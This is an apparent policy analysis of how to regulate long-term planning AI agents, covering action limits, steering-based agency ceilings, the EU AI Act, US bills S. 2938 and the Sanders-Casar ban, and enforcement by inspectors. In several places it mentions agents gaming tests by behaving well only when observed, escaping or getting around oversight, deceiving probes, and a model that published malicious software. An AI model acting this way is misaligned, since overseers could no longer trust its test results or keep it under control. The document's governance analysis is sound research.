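When agents work together, Osogami would count their actions jointly. If the billing agent takes 600 actions and passes its results to another agent that takes 600 more, each is below a limit of 1,000, but together they exceed it. Osogami represents such work as an "action graph", which shows how the actions depend on one another. A graph of *N* actions would be acceptable once regulators had shown that all graphs of *N* − 1 actions were strongly acceptable.

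A central controller could keep the count for all the agents it directs, and agents without a controller would have to report their actions to one another. Osogami admits that "we currently do not have a solution" for agents that cooperate by chance. This is a serious gap. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had intended its agents to work alone, so an operator following the rule would have counted about 1,200 separate sequences. Agents from different firms might not even exchange messages. One could change a shared database and another could act on the change, without either firm knowing the two were connected.

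A regulator could reduce the problem by limiting how many copies of an agent a firm runs and what those copies can share. However, a thousand unconnected agents could still cause a catastrophe that takes a million actions if each contributed a thousand.

### Ceilings on agency

Boddy and Joseph want to regulate agency as a property separate from intelligence. They propose three dimensions as a starting point:

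- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and patterns of decision across tasks.
- Independent operation is how far it proceeds without human oversight, making reasonable assumptions instead of asking for clarification.
- Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, changing its strategy when one approach fails.

A billing agent that always insisted on the same database design would have high preference rigidity. Guessing what an unlabelled column meant would show independent operation, and looking for another route when the firm's software blocked its access would show goal persistence.

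The dimensions don't include long-term planning, which was part of Chan and colleagues' account of agency. A system that wrote excellent thirty-year plans but asked about every detail could therefore be an LTPA with low agency. Boddy and Joseph also suggest that agents in critical infrastructure should have high persistence, for reliability, but low rigidity and independence. That combination could be risky, because one of the obstacles to the agent's goal may be a person trying to switch it off.

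To measure a dimension, developers would train a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a property from the numbers a model computes internally. To adjust it, they would add a vector *v* to those numbers while the model runs:

*h ← h + αv*,

where *h* is the model's internal state and *α* is the strength of the push. An operator would set an "agency slider" between −1 and 1, and a controller would vary *α* until the probe gave the chosen reading. Boddy and Joseph expect this to resist deception better than watching the model's output, since an agent might manipulate what it writes.

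Regulators could then require tests before deployment, set lower limits for sensitive industries, and ban any agent whose agency exceeds a fixed limit. Insurers could charge more for agents with more agency. Boddy and Joseph do not explain how to combine three measurements into one legal level, or what level would be dangerous.

### Evidence for agency sliders

Boddy and Joseph report no experiments and say the approach still needs empirical validation. They build on *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), in which Chen, Wu and colleagues trained probes to read what a chatbot inferred about its user's age, gender, education and social status. The best probes were 94% to 98% accurate on artificial conversations. Changing the chatbot's internal values altered its answers as intended in 93% to 100% of tests, with 30 questions for each attribute. For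 example, when the researchers set the user's status to low, the chatbot stopped offering direct flights to Hawaii and claimed there were none. This is good evidence that developers can adjust a chatbot's representation of its user, but it does not show that they can adjust its agency.

Yap (2026) ran a closer test in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*. Yap tried to steer five traits in a version of Qwen 3.5, testing it on 50 simulated tasks under 36 conditions. Without steering, the model averaged 1.04 requests for help from the user and 0.30 other actions per task. With a moderate push towards autonomy, it averaged 0.12 requests and 2.10 other actions. A much stronger push made it stop using its tools.

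Other results are less encouraging for the sliders. Steering persistence, one of Boddy and Joseph's dimensions, had no useful effect at any strength. All five vectors mainly changed whether the model asked or acted, so three separate sliders might control much the same thing. Steering the model towards deference made it consult its user less. One probe predicted attitudes to risk well, but steering along its direction only suppressed behaviour. A controller could therefore bring a reading down to the legal level without making the agent's behaviour any safer. All of Yap's measures came from tool use in a single model, and the reported tests increased each trait, whereas a ceiling requires reducing agency.

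Boddy and Joseph also expect a slider setting to mean the same thing across models and deployments. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) measured the steering strength needed to reach half the maximum effect, and compared it between chat and agent settings. Gemma-3-12B needed 62% as much strength in the agent setting, while Llama-3.1-8B needed about 21% more, though the Llama result was less certain. Pinto did not study agency. A controller could correct some of these differences by monitoring the probe, but the probe would have to remain accurate in the new setting.

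A legal limit on agency has to hold in nearly every case, and steering is not yet that reliable. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that steering worked on average for all seven prompt types tested, but often had the opposite effect in individual cases. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that vectors often work poorly when the prompts change. Steering can also make a model's writing less coherent. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits, but its coherence score was 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting. Agency sliders are therefore a reasonable subject for research, but not yet a basis for a legal limit.

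### Restricting a system that already exists

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for managing agents in a large enterprise, distinguishes what an agent can do from what its organisation authorises it to do. An action limit restricts only what the agent is authorised to do, whereas Cohen and colleagues would restrict the capability itself by stopping the developer before training begins.

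Osogami's regulator would decide about deployment after seeing evidence from a working agent. Boddy and Joseph's ceiling could also halt "further development", but a probe can only measure a trained model. A developer could take periodic readings during training and stop if they rose too high, which would be earlier than a check before release but later than Cohen's ban. In each case, a dangerous system might already exist when the rule first applied. It could escape during a test, or someone could steal it and remove the counter. A thief could also turn an agency slider up, since the same kind of vector that lowers autonomy might raise it.

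The effect of such a limit depends on how the law defines deployment. If deployment means release to customers, a company could run an agent without limit on its own research. A safer definition would include every run in which the agent can reach real systems, even by accident. A dangerous planner could still do harm within a very low limit on its actions. Osogami points out that AI can affect the physical world by persuading people to act. For example, an agent could persuade a government to adopt a thirty-year plan with a single document, which would count as one action.

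Deployment limits have some advantages over a ban on development. They apply to a planner that a second firm assembles from a permitted model, which a rule about training might miss, and regulators can relax them gradually as they learn from agents in use. They are most useful for agents that people can still stop. A dangerously capable agent might get around the limits, so there is a stronger case for not building it.

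A legislature could bring the two approaches closer by applying the action limit to training episodes as well. The limit would then cap a reinforcement learner's planning horizon, provided the law also restricted how many hours an episode could last.

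## Definitions in existing law and in bills before the US Congress

No legislature has written the definition of a long-term planning agent (LTPA) into law. The nearest legal texts define systems by their training compute, by how their general ability compares with people's, or by particular dangerous abilities. The European Union's AI Act is in force, while the two American texts, a testing bill from 2025 and a proposed ban from 2026, are still bills. The texts differ even more in their consequences than in their definitions. Under the AI Act, a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations must test it and report on it, whereas the proposed American ban would prohibit developing such a model.

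### High-impact capabilities in the EU AI Act

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because such capabilities are hard to measure, the article presumes that a model has them once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria that include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

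This definition depends on how capable the leading models are, not on a fixed level of danger. The best model would have high-impact capabilities even if all the leading models were harmless. A model that could escape human control might not have them if it only equalled last year's best. The compute threshold partly makes up for this because it does not rise automatically as models improve.

A model with systemic risk is legal, but its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to fulfil these extra duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other means.

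The code names loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must examine, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For each risk, the developer has to do the following:

1. Describe levels of risk in terms of measurable capabilities, including at least one level that the model has not reached.
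2. Test the model in a way that brings out its full abilities and guards against deliberate underperformance.
3. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error.
4. Continue to develop, release or use the model only if it is.

The last step could stop a project before release, so the code is closer to Cohen's proposal than the Act's wording is. However, the developer decides what is acceptable and relies largely on tests, so an agent could still pass by recognising the tests and behaving well only during them.

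The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and request that a developer reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine developers that refuse. These powers apply only if a company offers its model in the EU, so a company that trained a planner and used it only for its own research might avoid them.

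### Compulsory testing under S. 2938

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Developers of "advanced" systems would have to take part and, on request, hand over a system's code, training data and weights (its parameters). The duty applies to anyone who designs or substantially modifies such a system for commerce, "including by taking steps to initiate a training run", so it could begin before the system exists.

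According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills, the threshold for an advanced system is more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, ten times the European figure. Counting integer operations prevents a developer from lowering the total by doing some of the arithmetic in whole numbers. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

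The bill also defines artificial superintelligence, which Congress Docket paraphrases as AI that enables long-term autonomous operation, outperforms humans across domains, and could modify itself to get around human control. The first condition alone would cover the factory alarm sorter, but the other two exclude it. They would also exclude an agent that planned decades ahead but outperformed people only at hacking and persuasion, even though those skills might be enough for it to escape.

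That omission matters less than it would in a ban on superintelligence, because S. 2938 uses the definition only to describe what the testers should study. They would help Congress determine whether controlled systems could become superintelligent or escape human oversight, and would develop options for preventing this, including nationalisation. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

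Nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying with the programme, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. But developers would comply by taking part and providing the materials, whether or not the system passed. A developer that cooperated could lawfully release a model that had deceived its testers or tried to escape. "Deploy" also covers only giving access to people outside the company, so a developer could use the model internally in the meantime. The bill would therefore give the government much better evidence about dangerous systems, but no power to stop them.

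### Two versions of a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a much stricter law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They announced it on 3 September 2026 and released the full bill on 23 September. Sanders introduced it in the Senate that day as S. 5493, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day.

The sponsors narrowed part of their description of superintelligence in September. On 3 September, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also included any system able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". By 23 September, the first part of the definition covered only a system that "exceeds" human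 performance "across most domains", according to the press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

The change from matching to exceeding could decide whether some existing models are legal. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the first announcement, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means a system that matches or exceeds human performance at most cognitive tasks. If Brockman was right, Astra met the definition in the first summary. Under the later wording, a prosecutor would have to show that Astra was better than people in most domains, a stronger claim than Brockman's.

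Neither version specifies which people a system has to exceed. Suppose a regulator lists 100 domains, and a model does better than the average adult in 80 of them but better than the leading specialists in only 20. It would be superintelligent compared with the average adult but not with the specialists. "Most domains" also depends on the list, because splitting mathematics into thirty subjects and counting all manual trades as one would raise the same model's score.

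The part about disempowering humanity is closer to the reason for restricting LTPAs. The second press release left out the words "plan and execute", but the Associated Press, which received the bill before its introduction, still used them in its account, published by the Los Angeles Times as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. This test would exclude chess engines and delivery-route optimisers, however much compute their developers used. It would also exclude a system that could write a plan for seizing power but not carry it out. The test applies whether or not a system would ever have that goal, so it is strict in the same way as Cohen's proposal.

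### Precursor traits

The bill would also ban systems that are not superintelligent but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Del Schlangen, who analysed the text for the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, reports that the term means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. No one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed any of them. Unlike S. 2938, the ban would cover internal deployment.

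One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong report, also mentions evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and improving the design of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. These traits are much like the abilities Cohen wants regulators to list.

Cohen would use such a list to limit resources before anyone builds the system, whereas the Sanders-Casar bill would make a system illegal for having a listed trait. A regulator usually can't detect a trait until the developer has built the system, so a ban on precursors would stop a company from keeping a dangerous system but might not stop it from creating one.

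This could also discourage developers from testing their models, because a company that found its model could carry out unauthorised attacks would know it possessed an illegal system. Legal protection for companies that report such findings promptly could reduce this problem.

### A pause that starts below GPT-4

The House bill's temporary pause would apply to advanced systems before anyone tested them for these traits. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations, a figure the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until the department was fully staffed and had established its safety rules.

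Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, more than three years before Sanders introduced the bill. The pause would therefore begin at about half of GPT-4's training compute. It would prevent OpenAI from repeating that training run, but not necessarily from using better algorithms to train an equally good model with less compute.

The ban on fine-tuning would affect far more people than the ban on training. Meta used more than three times the threshold amount of computing power to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which is free to download. A small company that fine-tuned this model for a few hours to answer customers' questions would be modifying an advanced system. Read literally, the rule would also stop developers from fine-tuning a released model to fix a safety problem, so the sponsors would need to add an exception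 for such fixes if the text does not already contain one.

The pause has no fixed end date, and its length would depend partly on how quickly the president and the Senate filled the department's posts. Afterwards, companies would need permission to develop or distribute advanced models, and approval before deploying them, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. Models that are neither superintelligent nor precursors would thus be permanently subject to licensing.

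### Claude Mythos 5 under each definition

The classifications below apply these definitions to Claude Mythos 5, a recent Anthropic model that published malicious software during a misconfigured test. They are estimates, because some depend on the model's training compute, which Anthropic has not disclosed.

| Definition | Does Mythos 5 meet it? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: presumed high-impact capabilities, above 10²⁵ FLOP | Almost certainly | Testing, risk reduction and reporting, if Anthropic offers it in the EU |
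| S. 2938: advanced system, above 10²⁶ operations | Probably | Compulsory participation in the testing programme |
| S. 2938: artificial superintelligence | Probably not | None directly |
| Sanders-Casar: advanced system, at least 10²⁵ operations | Almost certainly | No further training or fine-tuning during the pause |
| Sanders-Casar: artificial superintelligence | Probably not | Permanent ban |
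| Sanders-Casar: system with a precursor trait | Very probably | Ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying it |

It is less certain that Mythos 5 reached the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, because most of the leading models that Epoch AI compared with GPT-4 used less than about 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic may have used more for Mythos 5, but the model's performance alone does not prove it.

There is stronger evidence that Mythos 5 falls short of superintelligence in general ability than that it lacks the power to disempower humanity. Models of its generation remain uneven in ability, and METR found that they did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. The International AI Safety Report 2026, cited in Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, judged that the relevant abilities of current systems were too weak to make loss of control possible, but it came out before Mythos 5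 and the break-ins of summer 2026. Even so, the ability to break into a few organisations is far short of the ability to overthrow a government.

The trait that brings Mythos 5 closest to the ban is unauthorised cyberattacks, given its malicious package and its out-of-bounds actions in the tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic could argue that the model had been told it was in a simulation, but that is no reason to exempt it from a law about what a system can do. Filters might help Anthropic's case more, because if they reliably blocked such attacks, a court would have to decide whether "system" meant the model alone or the model with its safeguards.

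### Whether the ban would cover AI already in use

Schlangen's main criticism in Reason is that the bill would outlaw systems for what they might lead to, including systems that companies already use. He relies partly on a press release in which the sponsors said that AI models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of traits. The sponsors also said that models can create new viruses, which may come close to a third trait on the list.

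The claim about research is open to more dispute than the claim about hacking. METR estimated that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before, and Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Suppose Anthropic made two years' worth of progress in one year. The acceleration is then worth one extra year, of which AI contributed 0.8. Without AI, the company would have made 1.2 years' worth, so the assistance raised its pace by a factor of

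*2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7*.

METR's plausible range for the overall speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times. With the same 80% share, AI would have multiplied the pace by about 1.2 to 2.1. A court might call the higher figure a great acceleration and the lower one a modest improvement. Replacing "greatly" with a numerical threshold, such as 1.5, would make the law clearer, but it would not make such a case easier to decide, because the threshold would fall inside the range.

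Schlangen argues that the word "automate" covers current models regardless of how much they accelerate research. That is true if automating some of the work is enough. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. But the bill refers to automating "the process" of research and development, which a defence lawyer could read as all or nearly all of it, and Claude does not yet meet that standard. Schlangen's conclusion is probably right, but the cyberattacks are better evidence for it than Claude's research work.

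The sponsors' public statements suggest that the bill is partly meant to cover existing systems. Casar said that it would "immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities" as well as ban superintelligence, and the department would supervise the removal of those capabilities. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Sanders's office, justifies this by citing the summer's hacking incidents and promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if they could not make their systems safe. Its argument is that a law enforcing those promises should not be shocking if the companies meant them. Still, a company's promise to pause until it has better safeguards is milder than a ban on possessing the model.

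Sanders answered the charge of alarmism by saying he would "rather be called an alarmist" than be a father or grandfather "asleep at the wheel", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Some people who build AI systems agree with him. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, endorsed the bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", the Los Angeles Times reports. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the present course. Their statements support banning superintelligence but do not address whether the precursor clause is too broad.

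### Vague and overbroad definitions

Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the definition of superintelligence would have to survive constitutional scrutiny. The US Constitution does not allow a criminal law so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or officials can enforce it arbitrarily. This matters for the Sanders-Casar bill because some violations could lead to prison.

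The phrase "could lead to" resembles one that the Supreme Court has rejected. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down the part of a sentencing law that covered any crime involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine a typical version of the crime, estimate how risky it was, and decide how much risk was enough, with little guidance. The Court did not object to laws that apply a standard of risk to what a defendant actually did.

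A prosecutor under the Sanders-Casar bill would have a real system to examine, which would help. But whether a trait could lead to superintelligence depends on future systems that nobody has built, so a judge would again have to estimate a hypothetical risk. The bill could solve this problem by making its six listed traits the complete definition, because a developer would then need to know only whether its system had one of them. If the traits were only examples, the broader test of whether a trait could lead to superintelligence could make almost any general improvement in AI a precursor.

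The recklessness requirement also gives defendants some protection. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing of a substantial risk and disregarding it. A programmer who had no reason to suspect that a model could attack other computers would not be guilty, but an executive who read test results showing that it could and carried on might be. Schlangen objects that the penalties should cover only intentional violations. But that limit would recreate the problem with the words "designed to" in the definition of an LTPA, because a company could deny the intent.

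A law can be overbroad without being vague if it clearly forbids too much, as a ban on every model above 10²⁵ FLOP would. American courts strike down a law as overbroad mainly when it restricts a substantial amount of protected speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, so a developer might challenge a ban on distributing models as overbroad. The government would have a better defence if the law concerned what a running system can do to computers or people rather than the ideas that its code expresses.

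Congress would have to exempt harmless systems that the law clearly covers. The AI Act offers one model, under which a developer can argue that its system poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the compute threshold. A ban on dangerous planners would need a higher standard of proof for such an exemption. It would not be enough for a developer to argue that its system behaved well in tests, but it might be enough to argue that the system can only play chess.

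### Lost innovation

Other critics warn that a slowdown could weaken American competitiveness, according to The Standard, which also reports that President Trump's administration has ruled out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. Landes adds that a pause without a parallel international agreement might give rivals an advantage without reducing the danger. The sponsors would address this by seeking agreements and using export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence too.

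The bill would also prevent some useful research. Outlook India reports that an unreleased version of Claude, while working on the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, improved a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two mathematicians examined the result. The bill might make such a model illegal even if people used it only to prove theorems, because the ban depends on a model's abilities rather than its use.

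This objection is much stronger against the pause and the precursor clause than against the ban on superintelligence. If the ban deprived companies of the benefits of a system that could disempower humanity, it would also avoid the risk of the system doing so. The pause, however, would stop useful work on many models that pose no such threat. Congress could reduce this loss by raising the pause threshold well above GPT-4's level and keeping 10²⁵ operations as a trigger for reporting, as in Europe.

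### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026, according to HK01. The next day, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the House bill's original supporters, said a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence should top the party's agenda from the first day of the new Congress.

None of the three bills has become law. S. 5493 and S. 2938 are with the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and H.R. 10538 is with the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Any that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced. Landes doubts that all Democrats would support a bill with 20-year prison sentences, and such a bill would face procedural hurdles in the Senate even with a majority. Trump could also veto it, and overriding a veto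 would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

The testing programme in S. 2938 might return as part of a larger package of technology laws. Sen. Blackburn's office has described a package that includes a programme with the same name, the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, in the Department of Energy. Such a programme may be easier to pass than a ban because it would collect evidence without forbidding any system.

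Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" that would cover only recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and thinks some Republicans might support it. Such a bill would avoid many arguments about what superintelligence is. However, Reason points out that the existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. According to the Los Angeles Times, some companies apply the term to any contribution by AI to improving a model, while others reserve it for AI that does the work fully autonomously.

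Under the broad meaning, a skinny bill would forbid a practice that is several years old. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Los Angeles Times that developers have long used each generation of models to help write the code for the next. On the sponsors' press call, Casar described a narrower process, in which models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. No company has achieved that, so a law using his description would not affect current systems. But a company could comply by having one employee approve each new version, even if that employee approved everything. To prevent this, the bill would have to specify how much of the work people must do, or limit how much a system may improve its successor before outsiders examine the result.

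## Enforcing a ban within one country

A ban on building dangerously capable LTPAs works only if someone discovers a forbidden training run before it finishes. To try to make a ban more enforceable, Cohen and colleagues propose mandatory reporting and production controls. The controls would apply to production resources, which are the models, hardware and other inputs that someone could use to build a dangerously capable LTPA.

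### What a regulator would have to control

The most important production resource is probably a large model trained to imitate text. Cohen would permit such a model, even though it already has most of the ability a planner would need. Large computer clusters also matter. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days, while one chip would need almost 800 years. A regulator could therefore register clusters and ignore single machines.

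A legislature would have to turn reporting and control into definite duties. One workable version would require anyone who holds a production resource to do four things:

- list each large model, the compute and objective used to train it, where the copies are and who can use them;
- notify the regulator before training a listed model any further;
- transfer models only to registered recipients, with both sides reporting the transfer;
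- give inspectors access to the code, the logs and the machines.

The regulator would then need the power to refuse a planned run, suspend one that has started, block a transfer, and order a company to seal or delete a model. Existing US law might allow some of this. The Defense Production Act, export regulations and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection powers are particularly promising for addressing AI risks, according to a memo described in the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*. These powers seem better suited to collecting information and restricting sales than to forbidding a kind of training, so a ban would probably need a new statute.

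### A firm plans a month-long horizon

Suppose the law sets the capability line at 10²⁶ FLOP and treats a planning horizon of a week or more as long. A firm has trained a base model on text with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model is above the line but legal, because it only imitates that text. The firm wants to train it further by reinforcement learning on simulated projects, such as running a small company for 30 days, with a single reward that depends on the bank balance on the last day. This training would take 10²⁵ FLOP on a rented cluster of 10,000 chips.

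The base model is already on the register. Two months before the training run, the firm files a plan, signed by a named officer, that gives the training code, the reward, the discount factor, the length of each episode, the amount of compute and the name of the data centre.

The firm enters five hours as the episode length because the computer simulates a month in that time. An inspector who reads the code finds that the simulated clock counts 30 days and that some decisions on the first day, such as whom to hire, bring benefits only in the last week. The law should count simulated time whenever it is longer than real time, since the agent learns to weigh consequences a month ahead however fast the simulation runs.

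The firm might also argue that its new run uses only a tenth of the permitted compute. Illinois has already closed this loophole in a transparency law. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed in July 2026, adds the compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run. By that count, the firm's planner would take 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice the limit. The regulator refuses permission, and the project stops before the new run begins.

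The firm may keep the base model and file a different plan. Suppose it gets approval for one-day episodes, then secretly lengthens them to 30 days halfway through the run. The regulator can check several things:

1. The data centre's records show how many chips ran and for how long, so the regulator does not have to rely on the firm for the amount of compute.
2. The firm has deposited a hash of its code, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody edits the file.
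3. Inspectors can rerun randomly chosen stretches of the training to see whether the declared code produces the saved versions of the model. If half the run used different code, five stretches would have a 97% chance of including some of it. If only 5% did, inspectors would need about 60 stretches for a 95% chance.

None of these checks would reveal a second run on a cluster that the firm never declared.

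Once inspectors find the longer episodes, the regulator orders the run to stop within hours. The order should also go to the data centre, so the firm cannot delay. By then the firm has a partly trained planner, which it must seal and then delete. The code and logs can serve as proof of the offence, so nobody needs to keep the model as evidence.

The firm would be liable for the unlawful training and the false filing. The officer who approved the change and any engineer who knew it was illegal would also be liable. The data centre would be liable only if it knew about the deception or ignored the order. The penalties have to fall on people and companies rather than on the planner itself, since *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that it is unclear how fines or social sanctions could be applied to an AI agent.

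### Retraining a permitted model

The firm in the example used 5% of the base model's compute to turn it into a planner, but much less might be enough. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, or 0.5% of the base model's compute, would take 1,000 chips about 29 days, and a cluster of that size would attract little attention. Counting the base model's compute as part of the run's total makes such a run illegal but does not help anyone find it.

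The best remedy is to control the base model. Its developer could keep the weights on registered machines and let customers retrain the model only through a service that checks the reward and the episode length. A customer retraining it to improve the tone of its emails would notice little difference. However, the service would let the developer see how its customers, some of them competitors, train their products. It would also offer no protection if someone stole the weights, because the thief could retrain the model anywhere.

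Openly released weights make this remedy impossible. In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen discussed academics who opposed California's SB 1047 because they study open models. He compared them to virologists who value research that makes viruses more dangerous because they see its benefits more clearly than its possible harms. He thinks a model with a substantial risk of causing critical harm should not be open, and that researchers could study it in a contained setting instead.

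A regulator could apply the same principle before release by asking whether cheap further training would turn the model into a forbidden planner. Testing this directly would mean building the forbidden planner, so developers could instead retrain smaller versions of the model, or use short episodes and estimate the effect of longer ones. Both methods leave considerable uncertainty, and if the regulator errs on the side of safety, many useful models will stay closed.

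A regulator cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. It could still prosecute anyone who uses them to build a planner, and it could require data centres to report large training runs. These measures would more easily catch a company that rents a thousand chips under its own name than one that spreads the work among many small accounts.

### A planner with no illegal parts

The firm described earlier, which kept the most profitable of many business plans, could rent its planner's two main parts from different suppliers, with one model writing the plans and another estimating their profits. The law should put the main responsibility for the planner on the firm that assembled it.

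Finding the assembler is harder. The regulator could require the two suppliers to identify their customers and report unusual patterns, such as a request for thousands of alternative plans for one goal. But many harmless customers make similar requests, and each supplier would see only its own half of the work. If the regulator merged the suppliers' records, it could see the whole pattern, but it would also see much of what other customers were doing. Chan and colleagues warned that even tracking the use of compute creates serious privacy risks, and customers' requests reveal far more than how much compute they use.

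The least intrusive version of the rule would cover only suppliers of models on the register, and would require them to send records to the regulator only when the volume of related requests passed a high threshold. A careful customer could stay below the threshold by using several accounts, so the rule would work best against firms that want to remain in business under their own names.

### Planners kept inside the laboratory

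Some of a planner's most valuable uses may never involve a customer. Clymer and colleagues reported in 2025 that some experts thought AI agents might soon do months' worth of software engineering on their own. A developer could keep such an agent for its own research.

The Illinois law partly covers internal use. The Illinois General Assembly's text requires a large developer to explain how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The 29-day training run could start and finish between two summaries.

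A ban on building these agents would apply throughout a training run, but the regulator would still need evidence that the run was happening. When a company rents a cluster, the data centre keeps its own records of the use, but a company that owns its data centre controls both sets of records. The regulator could compare them with the electricity supplier's figures, which would show that the machines were busy but not whether they were training a planning agent or answering customers' queries. Resident inspectors could look more closely at what the machines were doing, but only if the company had declared the site.

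### Trade secrets and unequal knowledge

The most important entries in the imagined firm's filing, its reward and episode design, are also commercially valuable. Illinois offers a partial solution. Auditors there can see unredacted material, but the developer may require them to read it on its premises and may restrict their notes and copies. State inspectors could work under similar conditions, with penalties for leaks.

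The state's access is weaker. The developer can redact the audit report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). If a ban used the same arrangement, a firm might redact the episode length as a trade secret, and the regulator could not tell whether the planner was legal. The regulator therefore needs the full report, even if the public gets a redacted one.

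Even with full access, a regulator depends on people who understand the system better. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should report safety information to government, industry and civil society because they hold much of what outsiders need. But even an honest developer may file an inaccurate report, since agents are likely to have information that the people they work for lack (*Governing AI Agents*).

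A regulator can narrow the gap by hiring experienced engineers. Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering its law, and that money could pay for some of these engineers, although the companies can probably offer higher salaries. Employees are another source of information. If 20 people know about an unlawful run and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. With five people, the chance is 41%. These figures are optimistic because real employees' decisions are not independent, especially if they all own shares in the company.

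The Illinois text requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers, with monthly updates. It also protects employees who report such dangers, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Other engineers who noticed longer training episodes might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. A ban should extend this protection to anyone who works on training or runs the machines, including contractors.

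### Inspectors in 2026

In 2026, no American institution could have handled the imagined case from filing to stop order. Existing measures mostly involved checking companies' own safety procedures.

| Measure | Who checks? | What do they check? | Could they stop the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
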